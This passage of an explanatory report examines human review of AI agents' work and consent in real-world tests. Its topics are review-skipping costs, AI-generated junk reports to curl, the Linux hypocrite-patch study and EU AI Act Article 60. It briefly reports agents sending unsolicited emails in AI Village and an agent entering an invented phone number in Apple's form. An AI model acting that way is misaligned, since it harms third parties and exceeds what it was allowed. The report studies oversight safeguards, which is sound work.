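Skipping a review makes sense if the time saved outweighs the harm from errors that get through. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured both in an experiment on draft client briefs. One group of reviewers was told that the drafter made errors 3% of the time, when the true rate was 30%. Reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of that group's 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the group's briefs. When reviewers were given the true rate, they looked something up in every review and let no wrong figure through.

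Trusting the drafter too much saved 21 minutes of checking per draft. The experiment's instructions counted each error as 600 minutes lost, so the errors lost an average of 0.225 × 600 = 135 minutes per draft. Skipping the checks would have saved time overall only if each error lost less than about 95 minutes. The instructions assigned these times, so they aren't measurements of actual work. The experimenters also planted the errors, and planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones.

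The paper recommends about 3/*q* audits without an error before anyone stops reviewing a kind of task, where *q* is the highest acceptable error rate. If the true error rate were *q*, that many audits would find no errors only about 5% of the time. If a review costs $100 and a missed error costs $10,000, skipping reviews is worthwhile when fewer than 1% of results contain an error. The company would therefore need about 300 clean audits, which would cost $30,000. An acceptable rate of one in 1,000 would require about 3,000 audits, more than twice as many as the 1,250 patients whose renewals Utah's physicians were to review before checking only samples.

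### Maintainers who never agreed to a test

From 2019, the maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, ran a bug bounty that paid people for reporting security faults. It led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. Then many people began using AI to write convincing reports of faults that didn't exist. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from more than 15% to less than 5% in 2025, so the maintainers had to read more than 20 reports to find a real vulnerability, up from fewer than seven.

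The curl project ended the bounty at the end of January 2026. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, explains in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the junk reports had become too much, but that in March the project began getting more reports, and better ones. In his weekly email of April 11, 2026, he estimated that reports were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate. More than 20 other open-source projects told him in an informal poll that they had seen the same trend.

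Better reports didn't reduce the work. By late May, according to *The pressure* (2026), curl was receiving more than one report a day, and Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them. For a real fault, he has to verify the claim, judge how serious the fault is, write a patch, find out when the fault entered the code and publish an explanation. He was working longer hours than ever and thought he might soon have to cut them.

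curl does benefit from these reports, because each real one leads to a repair. But the maintainers can't choose how fast the reports arrive. If a tester sent curl 250 of an agent's findings to measure its approval rate, that would be about eight months' worth of reports at one a day, on top of the existing queue. At the budget's $100 per review, fair payment would be $25,000. Stenberg would like companies that use curl to buy support contracts, so that the project can pay more developers.

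Projects have some ways to protect themselves. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned contributions made with AI tools in 2024, and curl bans people who submit AI junk. GitHub lets a project temporarily limit pull requests to people who have contributed before. GitHub's controls for security reports were weaker when curl tried them in February 2026. Curl's team had no direct way to block someone from within a report, label a report as AI junk, or publish a rejected report, and it returned to its previous platform, HackerOne, after a month.

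A tester should read a project's rules and ask its maintainers before sending anything. The request should say that an agent will do the work, how many submissions to expect, who will answer questions about them and whether the reviewers will be paid. The maintainers should be able to stop the test at any time. Asking first will exclude some projects and make the sample less representative. Using a private copy of a project with paid reviewers, as METR did, is a better way to deal with that than sending volunteers submissions without warning.

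### Flawed patches sent to Linux

Secrecy can make a test more realistic. In a study that became notorious in 2021, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip security faults into Linux. They sent its maintainers a few deliberately flawed patches under false identities. They said they had warned the maintainers as soon as anyone approved a patch, so that no flawed code would be merged. The university's ethics board had decided that the study wasn't research on human subjects.

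The maintainers disagreed because the researchers had used their time and trust without asking. In April 2021, after more suspicious patches arrived from the university, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned its contributions. Linux developers then had to recheck years of patches from people at the university, most of whom had nothing to do with the study. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

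Testers who plant bad patches to measure false approvals can get consent first. A project's leaders can agree to the test, and its reviewers can agree to a period of several months in which some patches may be planted, without knowing which. One person inside the project should hold the list of planted patches and be able to block every one before it's merged. At the end, the testers should tell reviewers which patches were planted. Reviewers may take extra care because they expect planted patches, but that is an acceptable drawback of not deceiving them.

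### What approval before release can't prevent

A maintainer can reject a faulty patch before it reaches users. But an agent with a browser or an email account can affect other people before it submits any work. For example, the agents in AI Village tried to send unsolicited emails. By the time someone can reject such an email, they have already spent time reading it.

In the App Store experiment, daily checks and human approval before release didn't stop the agent from putting an invented phone number in Apple's form. The researchers warned Apple in advance, which gave the company time to prepare for spam, but that isn't the same as asking its reviewers to take part.

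| Possible harm | Does approval of the finished work prevent it? | What else helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty code reaches users | Yes, if the reviewer notices | Gradual release, and a quick way to undo it |
| The agent emails strangers | No | A list of permitted recipients, approval of each message |
| The agent enters false information in a form | No | Approval before it submits the form |
| The agent deletes files or leaks data | No | Backups, and access only to what the task requires |
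| Submissions overwhelm reviewers | No | An agreed limit on their number |

Requiring approval for every action soon becomes expensive. If an agent takes 100 actions and each approval takes two minutes, the reviewer spends three hours and 20 minutes, which costs $333 at $100 an hour. Someone who approves 100 harmless actions in a row may also stop reading them. It makes more sense to let the agent work freely inside a sealed environment and ask for approval only when it wants to contact someone, spend money or do something irreversible.

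### European rules on real-world tests

The EU's AI Act requires several of these precautions for AI systems it classes as high-risk. An agent that screens real job applicants would usually be high-risk, but one that fixes bugs in Django normally wouldn't be. The Act exempts research and testing done before a product goes on the market, but according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), that exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions.

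The EU AI Act's *Article 60* sets the conditions for developers who want to run such a test outside a regulatory sandbox, which is a scheme where authorities supervise the testing themselves. The main ones are:

1. **Approval.** The developer submits a plan to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.
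2. **Registration.** The developer registers the test and must be based in the EU or have a legal representative there.
3. **Time limit.** The test may last up to six months. The developer can extend it by another six after notifying the authority and explaining why.
4. **Consent.** The people taking part give informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have their personal data deleted.
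5. **Protection of vulnerable people.** The developer protects participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability.
6. **Oversight.** People with suitable qualifications, training and authority oversee the test.
7. **Reversibility.** It must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.
8. **Incidents.** The developer reports serious incidents and fixes the problem at once, or else suspends or ends the test.

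The developer is also liable under EU and national law for any damage the test causes, and authorities can inspect it without warning. An organisation that uses the system during the test, such as an employer, must receive the relevant information and sign an agreement on who is responsible for what.

Developers must get participants' consent before the test begins. Article 61 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, requires them to first explain the test's nature and aims and any inconvenience it may cause. Article 60 makes an exception for law enforcement when asking for consent would make the test impossible. In that case, the test must not harm the people involved, and the developer must delete their data afterwards.

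These conditions would affect the design of a large live test. The 29-week comparison in the budget would exceed the six-month limit, so the developer would need an extension or more reviewers. Making the agent's actions reversible is harder. An employer can reconsider an applicant the agent rejected if the job is still open, but nobody can take back a sent email or a swallowed dose of medicine.

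Article 60 has applied since August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. A few days earlier, the European Union had extended it beyond the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, to AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states allow tests of AI in other products, including aircraft and machinery, once they have adopted their own rules and notified the European Commission. Those rules must include most of Article 60's conditions but need not include the one on reversibility.

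The same amendments postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products. The postponed parts include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so it's unclear how strictly authorities can enforce Article 60 before those dates.
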